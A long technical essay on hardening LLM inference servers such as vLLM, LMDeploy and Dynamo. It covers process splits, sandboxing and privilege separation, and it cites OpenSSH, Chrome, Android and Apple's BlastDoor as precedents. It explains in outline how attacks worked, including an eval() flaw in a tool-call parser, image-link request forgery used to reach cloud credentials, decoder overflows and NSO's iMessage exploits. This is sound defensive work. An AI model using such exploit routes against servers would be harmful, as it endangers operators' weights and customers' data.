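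Speed need not be a great obstacle to rewriting parsers in Rust. rav1d is a Rust version of dav1d, a C decoder for the common video format AV1. Prossimo, a non-profit project that pays for memory-safe rewrites, reported in May 2025 that rav1d was about 5% slower than dav1d. However, rav1d reuses dav1d's hand-written assembly code for the most demanding calculations, and Rust cannot check that code. The larger obstacle is the amount of code to rewrite. FFmpeg reads hundreds of formats, and nobody has rewritten all the code that handles them. An inference server could avoid much of that work by accepting only a few formats that have good Rust decoders.

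Memory safety would not have prevented the attack on vLLM's Qwen3-Coder tool-call parser. The parser was written in Python, which already protects ordinary code from buffer overflows. It was vulnerable because it passed the model's text to `eval()`, and a Rust program that passed the same text to a command shell would be just as dangerous.

The EPS flaw in image loading was similar, because it arose when Pillow passed an untrusted file to Ghostscript. Programmers can also omit checks in Rust, as happened when vLLM's optional Rust front end accepted token IDs outside the model's vocabulary. For tool calls, the effective defence is a parser that can only produce data and has no way to run the text as a command.

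### Sandboxing a library inside the process

Developers can also keep an old C library and confine it within the process. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) describes RLBox, a framework that researchers built with Mozilla to do this in Firefox.

The developers first compile the library to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that restricts code to an assigned region of memory. They then compile the WebAssembly to native machine code that keeps this restriction. The library can call only the outside functions that the main program gives it. RLBox also marks every value from the library as tainted, and the C++ compiler rejects code that uses a tainted value without a check. Without these checks, an attacker who controls an image decoder could return a false width or a bad memory address and cause an overflow in the main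 program.

If FFmpeg's JPEG2000 decoder had run in such a sandbox, the overflow in the vLLM video attack could have damaged only the sandbox's memory. The attacker could still have returned a false picture or kept the decoder busy, but could not have run commands on the server without also finding a flaw in the sandbox or in the code that checks its results.

Narayan and colleagues tested RLBox on Firefox's image, audio and video libraries and found modest overheads and only a minor effect on page load times. Firefox 95, released in December 2021, used RLBox for five smaller components, including a font library and a spelling checker.

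WebAssembly can be much slower than native code on heavy computation. *Not So Fast* (Jangda, Powers and colleagues, 2019) ran a standard set of processor benchmarks in two browsers and found that WebAssembly was on average 45% slower in Firefox and 55% slower in Chrome, and took 2.5 times as long in the worst case. Those programs were not media decoders, and browsers and compilers have changed since. As a rough guide, a 50% slowdown would add 10 milliseconds to a 20-millisecond image decode. Many services could accept that delay for a single photo, but it would add up over the thousands of frames in a long video.

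The method is also awkward to apply to vLLM. RLBox is made for C++ programs, but vLLM calls its decoders through Python packages such as Pillow and OpenCV, which someone would have to rebuild and maintain. RLBox also can't confine a hardware video decoder, because the decoding happens in the GPU and its driver. GitLab lists a flaw that let a request select a hardware decoder even though the operator had started the server with a software one.

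An in-process sandbox protects the program only from the library inside it. The Qwen3-Coder parser was part of vLLM's own Python code, so a sandbox around OpenCV would not have contained it. Nor would it contain code that fetches links, unless the developers also moved that code into the sandbox and removed its network access.

### Fixes that missed a path

Hardening works only if each check covers every route to the dangerous code. vLLM's developers have repeatedly fixed one route and left another open.

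After the video attack, vLLM's developers wrote a function to remove memory addresses from error messages and applied it at four places in the OpenAI-compatible interface. vLLM also has an Anthropic-compatible interface, but its responses did not pass through the function. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) lists five lines that still returned raw error text in the development code of 26 May 2026, so a malformed image could again reveal an address. The leak is small by itself, but it restored the first half of the worst attack in vLLM's record. The whole attack would work again only if the decoder had another suitable overflow.

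The 600-second audio limit had a similar gap, because vLLM's transcription endpoint passed the limit to the audio decoder but the chat endpoint called the same decoder without one. The advisory for the chat endpoint describes a file of a few kilobytes that expands to several gigabytes. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026), the transcription code checked the 25-megabyte limit only after reading the entire upload into memory, so an oversized file used the memory anyway. Version 0.24.0 fixed this.

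Three grammar libraries were vulnerable to short, badly constructed search patterns in output schemas, which can take an enormous time to compile. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) describes the original flaw in XGrammar and Outlines. The developers fixed it with a time limit but did not add the limit to LM Format Enforcer. OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026), published less than a month after the first advisory, calls this a "missed sibling". Version 0.26.0 fixed it.

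vLLM needed three fixes to load sparse tensors safely. The first only turned prompt embeddings off by default. The second, in version 0.13.0, turned on PyTorch's check of the positions listed in the tensor. But PyTorch stores that choice as one setting for the whole process. Later vLLM code switched the check on before loading each tensor and restored the old value afterwards. If one request contained two tensors, two threads could do this at the same time, and the first to finish could switch the check off while the second was still loading. The third fix removed this race in version 0.26.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026).

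The severity score for that third flaw looks low. GitLab scored the second flaw at 8.8, and NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* mentions possible memory corruption. The third let the same kind of invalid tensor reach the same expansion step, yet its score of 6.3 reflects only a limited loss of availability. An attacker has to win a race between threads, which makes memory corruption harder to achieve, but it would still be harmful.

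Request forgery bugs followed the same pattern. NVD's *CVE-2026-24779* lists 0.14.1 as the version that fixed the mismatched link checks, but the code for MiMo-V2-Omni kept skipping those checks until version 0.26.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026).

Most of these gaps arose because vLLM supports several request formats, four grammar libraries and many models, and its developers often put a check in the code that calls a parser instead of in one place that all callers must use. Each new interface or model then needs its own copy of the check. The developers seem to have learned from this with audio, since according to vLLM's current guide the 25-megabyte limit now applies to every kind of audio input. An operating-system memory limit on a separate decoding process would have covered every endpoint from the start, but it would not have corrected the tensor check or the error messages.

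The maintainers' severity policy is a partial reply. vLLM treats threats to availability as moderate, and the audio, search-pattern and tensor flaws that remained after the first fixes mostly threatened availability. The policy is fair for each flaw alone, but it works less well for the address leak, which had already served as half of a code-execution attack.

### Whether patching is fast enough

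vLLM's maintainers try not to give attackers a head start. They take reports privately, develop a fix with the reporter, and aim to publish the advisory and the corrected release close together, according to vLLM's *Vulnerability Management*. For more serious flaws, vLLM may warn selected vendors and large users a few days before the release. Everyone else learns of the flaw at the same time as the attackers.

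An attack on LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, shows how little time that can leave. LMDeploy fetched image links without checking whether they pointed to private addresses. The flaw, CVE-2026-33626, appeared in GitHub's main advisory database at 15:04 UTC on 21 April 2026. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports the first attack at 03:35 UTC the next morning, 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared. No exploit code was public, but the advisory named the affected file and parameter.

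Sysdig had set up the target as a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable server for watching attackers. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. One tried to fetch the server's cloud credentials through an image link. Others looked for databases and internal web services on the same machine, and one tried to disconnect LMDeploy's engines from each other. The attacker evidently understood how LMDeploy worked and was not just testing whether the flaw was real.

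The 12-hour figure depends on which publication date is used. The advisory had appeared in LMDeploy's own repository on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig doesn't count from that date because such notices are hard to find by searching. It also set up the honeypot only after the main advisory appeared, so it couldn't have seen earlier attempts. One attack on one honeypot can't establish how quickly attackers usually move, but it does show that updating weekly or monthly can be too slow, even for a server much less popular than vLLM.

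Some controls would have worked before the patch. Sysdig recommends blocking outbound connections from inference servers except to the few services they need. It also recommends a setting on Amazon's cloud that requires a session token before the server can fetch credentials, which a simple image link cannot obtain. Both take little effort and let the parsers stay where they are. Moving LMDeploy's image loader to another process with the same network access would not have helped.

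AI tools are likely to make it harder to patch in time. Sysdig argues that a language model can write an exploit from a detailed advisory, although it has no direct evidence that this attacker used a language model. AI systems are also finding new flaws in media libraries. In August 2025 Google announced the first 20 flaws found by its Big Sleep system, mostly in open-source software such as FFmpeg and the image library ImageMagick. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

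Defenders benefit from these discoveries if the fixes reach them. A fix to FFmpeg may have to wait for a new release of OpenCV, which includes its own copy, and then for the operator to update their vLLM installation. Each step can take longer than the 12 hours in the LMDeploy case. Maintainers also have to sort real findings from bad ones. llama.cpp's developers require a working demonstration with every report and refuse reports written entirely by AI.

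More bug-finding should eventually leave fewer flaws in the decoders. Until then, an operator who must accept images or video from strangers should expect to run a vulnerable decoder some of the time. Limiting inputs and installing updates promptly reduce the risk, but they don't restrict what an attacker can do after taking control of the decoder.

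## The case for separating CPU work from GPU work for speed

Serving engineers moved much of the parsing away from the model because GPUs were waiting for it to finish. They justify the separation by throughput, scaling and request routing. Their announcements and guides don't present the resulting process boundaries as a defence against attackers, but those boundaries still determine which process an attacker gets into.

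### Python's interpreter lock

Much of vLLM and SGLang is Python code. Standard Python has a global interpreter lock, or GIL, which allows only one thread in a process to run Python code at a time. Each process has its own lock, so two processes can run Python code at the same time on two processor cores.

The GPU can't start a step until the engine's CPU code picks the requests to run, prepares their inputs and launches the work. Each step gives every active request one more token and may take only a few milliseconds. If the engine's thread has to wait for a lock held by another thread that is tokenizing a prompt or formatting a reply, the GPU finishes its step and sits idle.

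Suppose a step takes 13 milliseconds on the GPU, and the web-serving code needs the lock for 6 milliseconds per step. If the engine has to wait for that code to finish before starting the next step, each step takes 19 milliseconds and the GPU is idle for almost a third of the time. In separate processes, the two kinds of work overlap and each step takes 13 milliseconds.

Tokenizer libraries are usually written in Rust or C++, which don't have Python's global interpreter lock. But vLLM and SGLang call them through Python. PyTorch's *SMG*, a blog post by the developers of a serving gateway, reports that this made tokenizing a bottleneck in their production systems. Native code can release the lock while it works, so the lock mainly slows the Python code around each call. Faster GPUs make the problem worse, because the same delay takes up a larger share of a shorter step.

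Python has offered an optional build without the global interpreter lock since version 3.13. If serving engineers adopted it, they would have less reason to use separate processes for speed, but an attacker who took over a shared process could still reach everything in it.

### vLLM's first split

vLLM's API server and engine once shared a process. Before releasing version 0.6.0 in September 2024, the developers measured where the time went when one H100 GPU ran Llama 3 8B, a small language model. The API server took 33% of the time, and scheduling and input preparation took 29%. The GPU was running the model for only 38% of the time.

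Much of the API server's work was sending replies. Under light load, the model produced a token every 13 milliseconds, so the server had to format and send about 76 pieces of text per second to each customer. With hundreds of customers, this work competed with the engine for the lock.

The developers moved the API server, including the tokenizer, into its own process and connected it to the engine with ZMQ, a messaging library.

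vLLM reported that version 0.6.0 had 2.7 times the throughput of version 0.5.3 with the 8-billion-parameter model, and 1.8 times with a 70-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. Those gains came from several changes together, and the announcement gives no separate figure for the process split. Reusing Python objects instead of creating new ones raised throughput by 24%, for example, and scheduling several steps at once added 28% on the larger model.

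The time measurements give a rough upper limit on the speedup from the split. Removing the API server's 33% would make the 8-billion-parameter model about 1.5 times as fast at most. Overlapping all the CPU work with the GPU's would make it about 2.6 times as fast, close to the total gain that vLLM reported. The larger model probably gained less because its GPUs were already busy for more of each step.

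### The V1 redesign

After the first split, the engine still converted output tokens into text and searched that text for stop strings, which are phrases that end a reply. Version 0.6.0 did this work during the next GPU step so that the GPU didn't have to wait, but this meant the engine sometimes ran one extra step for a reply that had already ended.

vLLM's V1 redesign, announced in January 2025, led to the present layout, in which the API server converts the output to text. Red Hat (2025) compared vLLM 0.8.1, which used V1, with version 0.7.3 and described the improvement as substantial. The newer version also handled images differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the process layout.

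The two redesigns also made parser flaws less dangerous. In version 0.5.3, the API server, the scheduler and the first worker ran in one process. If the 2025 flaw in the Qwen3-Coder tool-call parser had existed then, an attacker's code would have run in the process that held the weights, or one GPU's share of them. By the time the flaw appeared, the parser ran in the API server's process, separate from the weights.

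### Shepherd Model Gateway

Shepherd Model Gateway (SMG) moves almost everything that doesn't need a GPU out of the inference engine. Simo Lin and Chang Su of the LightSeek Foundation created the Rust program, which sits between customers and engines such as vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. It tokenizes text, prepares images, extracts tool calls and reasoning, and converts output tokens back into text. The gateway and the engine exchange tokens over gRPC, a protocol that lets programs call each other across a network.

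Images required the most work. SMG's developers rewrote large parts of the image-processing code in Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used Python library, and now support eight families of vision models. The engine receives arrays that are ready for the model, so it doesn't need to open the customer's image file.

The developers tested SMG with eight models on H100 GPUs, comparing gRPC with ordinary web requests between the gateway and the engine. They found no meaningful difference with one request at a time. With 256 at a time, gRPC gave about 8% more throughput, and with prompts of 7,800 tokens the average gain was 12.2%. The largest gain was with a compressed 70-billion-parameter model, which produced 1,150 tokens per second with gRPC and 327 with web requests, a 3.5-fold difference.

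PyTorch's post attributes these gains mainly to gRPC's compact format, which avoids writing and reading JSON, so the test is weak evidence for the post's opening argument about tokenizing. JSON seems unlikely to explain the 3.5-fold gain by itself, because a prompt of 7,800 tokens is only tens of kilobytes of text, and a computer can usually process that much JSON in under a millisecond. The 8% and 12.2% averages are a better guide to what an operator should expect.

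SMG also lets operators update the gateway and the engine separately. The developers present this as a convenience, but it would also help with security patches. An operator could replace a vulnerable tool-call parser without restarting the engine and reloading hundreds of gigabytes of weights. That would remove one reason to delay a patch, which matters because attackers may act within hours of an advisory.

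### vLLM's Rust frontend

vLLM's own Rust frontend, the optional replacement for the Python API server, is a smaller change. It communicates with the same Python engine core through the same kind of ZMQ socket. Inferact's *vllm-frontend-rs*, the original project page from a company that works on vLLM, describes a web server, a chat-template and tool-call layer, a tokenizer and a client for the engine. Python still starts the whole system and launches the Rust program as a subprocess.

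The frontend was available by June 2026 in vLLM 0.22.0, whose release notes call it experimental. Version 0.26.0 added video and audio support in July. A vLLM maintainer wrote in June that the developers planned to make the frontend the default "soon", but the examples for version 0.32.0 and later in NVIDIA's guide *vLLM Sidecar* still enable it with an environment variable.

The benefit depends on the workload. *Enable Rust frontend (VLLM_USE_RUST_FRONTEND=1)* (chunfangamd, andyluo7 and haic0, 2026) tested the Rust frontend with the MiniMax-M2.5 model on AMD GPUs as part of a public benchmark. The time to first token fell by about 8% with 1,000-token prompts and by about 22% with 8,000-token prompts. Throughput stayed about the same, since the frontend doesn't change how the GPUs run the model.

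A faster frontend should help more when requests need a lot of preparation and the model is small enough to leave the GPU idle. For a large model with long replies, most of the time goes to generating tokens, and the frontend can't shorten that time.

The Rust frontend can also run on its own machine, with the engines on others. In the ordinary set-up, however, an attacker who took over the frontend would face the same socket and engine core as before.

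### Render, generate and derender

vLLM's newest design turns the work before and after generation into a separate service. vLLM's *Renderer APIs* gives three reasons for this. Operators can run the service on machines without GPUs, other systems can use vLLM's request preparation without running a full engine, and the engine can become a service that only takes in and puts out tokens.

An operator starts the first service with `vllm launch render` and the engine with `vllm serve --tokens-only`. The receipt request from earlier would then go through three steps:

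1. **Render.** The program that coordinates the request sends the chat message to the render service. The service fills in the chat template, tokenizes the text and prepares the photo for the model. It returns a generation request that contains token IDs.
2. **Generate.** The coordinating program passes that request to the engine, which runs the model and returns the IDs of the tokens it generated.
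3. **Derender.** The coordinating program sends those IDs back to the first service along with the original chat request. The service converts them to text, separates the reasoning from the answer, and extracts any call to the currency tool.

The last step needs the original request because the parsers use its tool definitions and other settings. According to vLLM's *Derenderer APIs*, the service uses the same tool-call and reasoning parsers as an ordinary vLLM server, so it should give the same result.

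That only works if the operator configures both steps identically. If the render service has the wrong reasoning parser, it reports no error and may put part of the model's reasoning in the answer or treat part of the answer as reasoning. An application that hides reasoning from customers could then reveal some of it.

Splitting the work also loses context that a single server would have. With some tokenizers, whether a word begins with a space depends on the token before it. The derender step therefore also needs the last few prompt tokens. Without them, the reply from a model such as Llama 2 can lose its first space.

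Stop strings are harder to handle. If the reply is complete, the derender step can cut the text at the right place. If the reply is streamed, the customer may already have received the start of the stop string when the rest arrives, so the service rejects streaming requests that use stop strings. Streaming also takes more work when a tool-call or reasoning parser is in use, because the service stores nothing between pieces of a reply.

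The render service doesn't need to load the model's weights or run on the same machine as them. This puts the tokenizer, media decoder and tool-call parser further from the weights than in a standard vLLM server. This separation doesn't settle whether the engine can safely trust the tokens and arrays it receives. The engine also still needs the output schema, which it enforces during generation.

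### Dynamo's frontend

NVIDIA's Dynamo has a similar split. Its frontend, a web server that NVIDIA describes as having built-in preprocessing and routing, tokenizes a prompt and then chooses an engine for it. NVIDIA's *Writing a Rust Unified Backend* shows that engines connected to Dynamo work with requests the frontend has already preprocessed.

Tokenizing first is useful for routing. If one of ten engines has already processed the first 5,000 tokens of a conversation, Dynamo can send the next message to that engine to avoid processing them again. To do this, the router must have the prompt's tokens before it picks an engine.

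Dynamo can also connect to vLLM through a sidecar, a helper program that uses only the CPU and runs beside the engine. NVIDIA says the sidecar leaves vLLM's engine process unchanged. It is still experimental, but it shows that operators can add a separate frontend without changing the engine's code.

Dynamo's frontend moves less media parsing off the GPU worker than SMG or vLLM's render service does. According to NVIDIA's *Encoder Disaggregation*, one worker in the standard set-up decodes and prepares the media, runs the vision encoder and generates the answer. The frontend therefore passes the photo of the receipt to the worker without decoding it. NVIDIA addresses this with a second kind of service.

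### Separate encoder services

A vision encoder is the part of a model that turns pixels into embeddings, the arrays that the language part of the model takes as input. It has its own weights and normally runs on a GPU. The riskier media decoder, which produces the pixels, is separate code, and a service can move one without the other.

Engineers separate the encoder because it interferes with text generation. According to NVIDIA, encoding the images or video in a media-heavy request takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. If encoding shares a GPU with the language model, one customer's ten-page scan can delay another customer's plain-text answer. Separate encoders also let an operator add GPUs for images without adding copies of a much larger language model.

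vLLM's *Encoder Disaggregation for Scalable Multimodal Model Serving* reports a test on four A100 GPUs with a 4-billion-parameter vision model. The developers compared four complete copies of the model with one encoder and three copies for the remaining work. They looked for the highest request rate at which 99% of requests met two limits: 20 seconds to the first token and 100 milliseconds for each later one.

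With a short prompt and one image, a separate encoder raised the rate only from 23 to 24 requests per second. The rate doubled from 6 to 12 with four images, and rose from 8 to 18 with one image and a prompt of about 2,000 tokens. A service that handles one photo and a short question per request would gain very little speed from a separate encoder, so speed alone might not justify adopting one.

SGLang has the same feature, and its developers also designed it for requests with several images. LMSYS's *EPD Disaggregation* (2026) recommends adding encoder servers to shorten the time to first token, and its example benchmark uses eight images per request.

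The table shows where each system opens the media file and where it runs the neural encoder.

| Service | Media decoding | Neural encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SMG | Moves to the gateway | Stays with the engine |
| vLLM's render service | Moves to the render service | Stays with the engine |
| Dynamo's frontend, standard set-up | Stays with the worker | Stays with the worker |
| Dynamo's encoder workers | Moves to the encoder worker | Moves to the encoder worker |
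| vLLM's separate encoder | Moves fully only in some cases | Moves to the encoder instance |

Dynamo's encoder workers move the media decoder away from the workers that hold the language model. They open the file, run the encoder and send only embeddings to the language model's workers. The decoder still runs next to the encoder's weights, but these are usually a small part of the whole model.

vLLM's design is less clear. The original announcement describes the language instance as receiving a hash of each image, a short identifier computed from its contents, and no pixel data. Yet the summary of a November 2026 post by vLLM (2026) lists requests that carry only metadata among "recent advances", which suggests that earlier versions could still send the media itself.

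The announcement also lists better parameter loading in encoder instances as future work, so early encoder instances may have loaded more of the model than they needed. If they also loaded the language model's weights, moving the media decoder into those instances would have done little to separate the decoder from the weights.

### Boundaries with a way back

A boundary built for speed can have exceptions that would be unacceptable in one built for security. According to vLLM's *Disaggregated Encoder*, the language instance can normally process audio and video from metadata and embeddings without decoding the media again, but if any item in the request lacks metadata, the proxy sends the raw media for the whole request.

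This fallback is sensible if the goal is to answer the customer, but it also lets a malformed video reach a decoder on the language model's side, where the operator may have assumed no decoder would run. A security boundary would have to reject the request instead.

Tool-call parsing has similar fallbacks. Some parsers change how the engine has to decode its output, and for those vLLM recommends a mode where the generating server does the parsing. The release notes for NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0* describe tool-call and reasoning parsers that run in Dynamo itself, with the engine's own parsers as an alternative. Both fallbacks help more models work correctly, but they put a parser back on the engine's side of the split.

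vLLM's one-GPU default, which leaves the grammar engine in the process that holds the weights, follows the same logic. One GPU doesn't need the coordination that several do, so vLLM avoids the extra communication.

These systems do have other security measures. SMG has encrypted connections, user authentication and a sandbox for plug-ins. The derender service rejects oversized inputs before it parses them, and vLLM listed that change under security in version 0.26.0. vLLM also tells operators to let requests change certain media-processing settings only if they trust the clients. These measures control who can use a service and how much work each user can demand, but they don't limit what the parser's process can do once an attacker controls it.

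## The case for running parsers without privileges

Security engineers who favour isolation assume that an attacker will eventually take over a parser, so they try to limit what the attacker gains. A process boundary, even one built for speed, keeps the parser out of the memory that holds the weights. The attacker's remaining access depends on the parser's privileges, meaning the files, devices, network connections and kernel functions that the operating system lets the parser use. An image decoder needs almost none of these, since it only reads bytes, does arithmetic and returns pixels.

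The GPU worker can't give up its access as easily as a parser can. According to a paper on confidential inference from Anthropic, running a model requires full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. But the worker needs the inputs only as numbers, so another process can parse the customer's files.

### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH is a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. Its server once ran entirely as the superuser, the account with unlimited rights, because it had to use a private key and start sessions for other users. A memory error almost anywhere in the server could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

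*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting the server into two processes for each connection. A small monitor keeps superuser rights. Its child process handles the network traffic, but first switches to an otherwise unused account and confines itself to an empty directory where it can't create files. When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request through a local socket.

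The monitor accepts only a short list of requests, which changes as the login proceeds. At the start, the child can send only two kinds of request. If it sends any other kind, the monitor shuts down.

The child can request that the monitor sign a value with the private key, but it can't request the key itself. An inference engine could restrict its parsers the same way. A parser could request text generated from a list of tokens, but no message it could send would return the weights.

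Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. Two thirds of the code, including libraries, then ran without privileges. They concluded that the new design would have contained all five of the known flaws they examined, each of which had given attackers superuser rights. One was in zlib, a compression library from another project, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. The video flaw in vLLM also came from another project's code.

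The split caused no significant slowdown, but the two processes exchanged little data. A media decoder has to return whole images, so the result may not hold there. An intruder in the child process could also still connect to other machines or exploit a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Even so, OpenSSH's developers came to rely on the method, and a note distributed with OpenSSH describes it as mandatory.

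### The Rule of 2

Chrome's developers use a simple test to decide which code needs this treatment. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows code to have no more than two of these properties:

- it handles untrustworthy input
- its programmers wrote it in an unsafe language
- it runs with high privilege

The rule dates from 2019, according to Willison (2025) in *Chromium Docs*. Chrome's security team generally won't approve a new feature that has all three properties.

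Chromium treats input as untrustworthy if it has a complicated format or comes from a source that the program can't verify. It counts C, C++ and assembly as unsafe languages, and Rust, Go, Java and Python as safe ones. Code in a safe language still counts as unsafe if it passes the input to unsafe code, as Android's BitmapFactory does when it's called from Java and hands images to a C++ library. By the same reasoning, Pillow and OpenCV are unsafe even when a Python program calls them.

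In Chromium, any process that runs under a person's user account counts as high-privilege. For an inference server, a reasonable equivalent is any process that holds the weights or can open the weight files. vLLM's API server meets that definition by default because it normally runs as the same user and in the same container as the workers.

The table applies the rule to vLLM's default set-up and notes where llama.cpp differs. Every parser in it handles untrustworthy input.

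| Parser | Language of the code that reads the input | Breaks the rule? | Simplest way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Python | No | No change needed |
| Tokenizer | Usually Rust; C++ in llama.cpp | Only in C++ | Use a memory-safe tokenizer |
| Image decoder | Mostly C, behind Python | Yes | Decode in an unprivileged process |
| Audio and video decoders | C and C++, behind Python | Yes | Decode in an unprivileged process |
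| Loader for prompt embeddings | C++, behind Python | Yes, if the operator turns it on | Leave it off, or load it in an unprivileged process |
| Tool-call parser | Python, or Rust in the optional frontend | No | No change needed |
| Grammar engine | C++ in XGrammar; mainly Rust or Python in the others | Yes, with XGrammar | Choose a memory-safe library, or remove the engine's privileges |

Chromium's developers wrote the rule mainly to prevent memory errors, which caused all but about five of Chrome's 130 public critical flaws as of March 2019. It is a poor guide to other kinds of mistake, and vLLM's Qwen3-Coder tool-call parser would have satisfied it. An operator who builds an unprivileged process for images should therefore also consider one for tool calls, even though the table doesn't require it.

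Chromium makes an exception for RE2, a C++ library that evaluates search patterns, because its pattern language is limited and developers have tested it against hostile input for years. The grammar engine XGrammar doesn't yet warrant the same exception because it is much newer and short patterns have already stalled it.

Developers can also use the rule to justify removing a sandbox. Android 16 lets audio decoders run inside an app's own process if they are memory-safe. Android Developers, Google's reference site for programmers, lists "sandboxed" and "memory safe" as alternative security models for a decoder. Google made the change to improve efficiency. It estimated that communication between processes took up to half of the processor time spent on AAC, a common audio format, according to Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android 16 even better at streaming music* (2025). In April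 2025 Android Authority found no decoder using the new option on a Pixel 9 Pro, because the decoders first had to be rewritten in a language such as Rust.

### Android's media server

Before Android 7.0, a single process called mediaserver handled most audio and video. In 2015 researchers disclosed a series of flaws in Stagefright, the media library it used. Austin and Vander Stoep (2016), of Android's security team, explain that the flaws were serious because mediaserver could use the camera, microphone, phone, Bluetooth and internet connection. Most of the flaws were in code that read file formats and decoded media, and that code needed hardly any of this access.

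Android 7.0 split mediaserver into several processes. It put the decoders in a sandbox that couldn't use the camera, microphone or internet, and a filter limited the system calls (requests to the kernel, for example to open a file) that they could make.

The Android Open Source Project's *Media framework hardening* credits the change with significantly reducing the severity of most media flaws. Phone makers had to update their own code, much of which assumed that everything ran in one process. Alongside isolation, the same release hardened the code with checks for integer overflows, which Austin and Vander Stoep say would have stopped most of the reported Stagefright flaws.

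Google's security research team, Project Zero (2026), later tested whether control of an Android decoder was still useful to an attacker by building a complete attack on the Pixel 9 that required no action from the phone's owner. The phone automatically transcribed incoming audio messages, and a flaw in a Dolby audio decoder let the researchers take over the decoder's sandboxed process. They then used a flaw in the driver for a video-decoding chip to take over the kernel.

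An audio decoder has no use for a video chip, but the sandbox allowed access to it. In a follow-up on the chip's driver, Google Project Zero (2026) reports finding three flaws in a couple of hours. The Pixel 10 doesn't have that driver, so the team examined its replacement and found another way into the kernel after two hours' work (Google Project Zero, 2026). Google fixed the replacement driver 71 days after the report.

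A decoder on an inference server would have the same problem if it could use the GPU. Hardware video decoding is fast, but it gives an intruder access to a large driver that runs with kernel privileges.

### Apple's BlastDoor

Apple introduced a stricter sandbox for iMessage in iOS 14, released in 2020. The sandboxed service, BlastDoor, parses most of the untrusted data in a message before other parts of the phone use it. Groß (2021), of Project Zero, found that BlastDoor had almost no access to files and none to hardware drivers or outbound network connections. A different process downloaded attachments. BlastDoor returned its results as a structured message with a defined type for each field.

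Apple's developers wrote most of BlastDoor in Swift, a largely memory-safe language, though some older C and Objective-C parsers still ran inside it. They also slowed down repeated attacks by making the phone wait twice as long to restart BlastDoor each time it crashed, up to about 20 minutes. According to Groß, an attack that needed many crashes would now take hours instead of minutes.

Some evidence suggests that these changes worked. In December 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, described iMessage attacks on journalists and said it did not believe the attacks worked on iOS 14. But attackers found other routes within a year.

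NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, sold an attack known as FORCEDENTRY, which avoided BlastDoor by using an image parser that Apple had left outside it. As Beer and Groß (2021) explain, iMessage used a separate process to make GIFs loop. That process identified GIFs by file name, but the image library identified the format from the file's contents. An attacker could therefore send a PDF named as a GIF and reach a vulnerable PDF decoder. This mismatch exposed more than 20 image formats. Apple moved GIF decoding into BlastDoor in iOS 15.

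vLLM's EPS flaw had a similar cause, because Pillow also picks a decoder from the contents of a file. A parser should refuse every format that the operator hasn't chosen to support, whatever name or type the sender gives the file.

The GIF process had its own, weaker sandbox. The attackers escaped it without a memory error, using the messages it exchanged with a more privileged service. Beer and Groß (2022) found that the message system accepted the expected types of object and any type derived from them. A field with a very general type could therefore contain almost anything, including an object that ran instructions when the receiver rebuilt it. Beer and Groß argue that the code an intruder can reach from a sandbox should be "minimal, enumerable and reviewable".

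BLASTPASS, a later NSO attack that Citizen Lab reported in September 2023, worked inside BlastDoor. According to Beer (2025), in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, it took over the sandboxed process and then parsed the phone's later messages itself to find one that contained the key to the next stage of the attack. Beer never obtained that stage, but thinks it very likely contained a way out of the sandbox. He also found that the sandbox now allowed access to graphics drivers, which Groß had found blocked in 2021.

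If BlastDoor had used a new process for each message, the attack could not have intercepted later messages in this way. On an inference server, the later inputs would be other customers' documents.

Beer concludes more generally that isolating processes makes an attack longer but doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of code a stranger can reach. The phone cases support this. NSO's customers have the resources for long attacks, and so do some of the people who want a leading AI company's weights. Isolation will deter them less than it deters an ordinary criminal, so an operator still needs to remove unused decoders and install updates.

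### A restricted parser for an inference server

These cases suggest a fairly complete set of restrictions for a parser process. Most operating systems provide the controls needed to enforce them, and on Linux an operator can apply all of them without changing the kernel.

| What to restrict | Setting | What it denies an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| User account | An account that no other component uses | Debugging or stopping the engine; opening its files |
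| Files | Read-only access to the parser's own code and settings; no weights, passwords or keys | Copying the weights from disk |
| Devices | No GPU or other hardware | Attacking the drivers |
| Network | No connections; another component fetches media | Sending stolen data out; reaching internal services |
| System calls | A short list of permitted calls; the kernel kills the process if it makes any other | Using flaws in the rest of the kernel |
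| Resources | Fixed limits on memory, processor time and child processes | Starving other programs |
| Lifetime | One request | Intercepting other customers' inputs |
| Formats | A few that the operator has chosen | Reaching obscure decoders |
| Reply | A fixed format that the receiving process checks | Attacking the engine through its own parser |

A tokenizer or image processor often needs small files that come with the model, such as its vocabulary. The operator has to copy these files into a separate directory, because giving the parser access to the whole model directory would expose the weights.

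The media fetcher can connect to the internet but never interprets the contents of a file. It checks the link against the list of permitted hosts, downloads up to the size limit and passes the bytes to the decoder through a pipe. An attacker who took over the decoder would have no network connection, and a forged link would reach only a component that can't decode images. The fetcher still needs protection against request forgery.

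The right memory limit depends on the service. A service that reads receipts could cap images at 25 million pixels, which take 100 megabytes at four bytes each. A limit of 512 megabytes for the whole process would then leave room for the decoder's working copies. If a malicious file pushed the process past that limit, the kernel would kill only that process and the customer would get an error.

The quickest way to restart the parser for every request is to prepare one process and copy it each time (forking), but every copy has the same memory layout. If one request leaks an address, as vLLM's error messages once did, an attacker can use it against the next copy. Starting a fresh program each time gives it a new layout but takes longer. A compromise would be to prepare a small pool of fresh processes in advance and use each one once.

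Apple's growing delay after a crash would also need to change. An iPhone has one owner, but an inference server has many customers, and a delay that applied to all of them would let one attacker block everyone else. The server should instead slow down or suspend the account that caused the crashes.

### Checking the parser's reply

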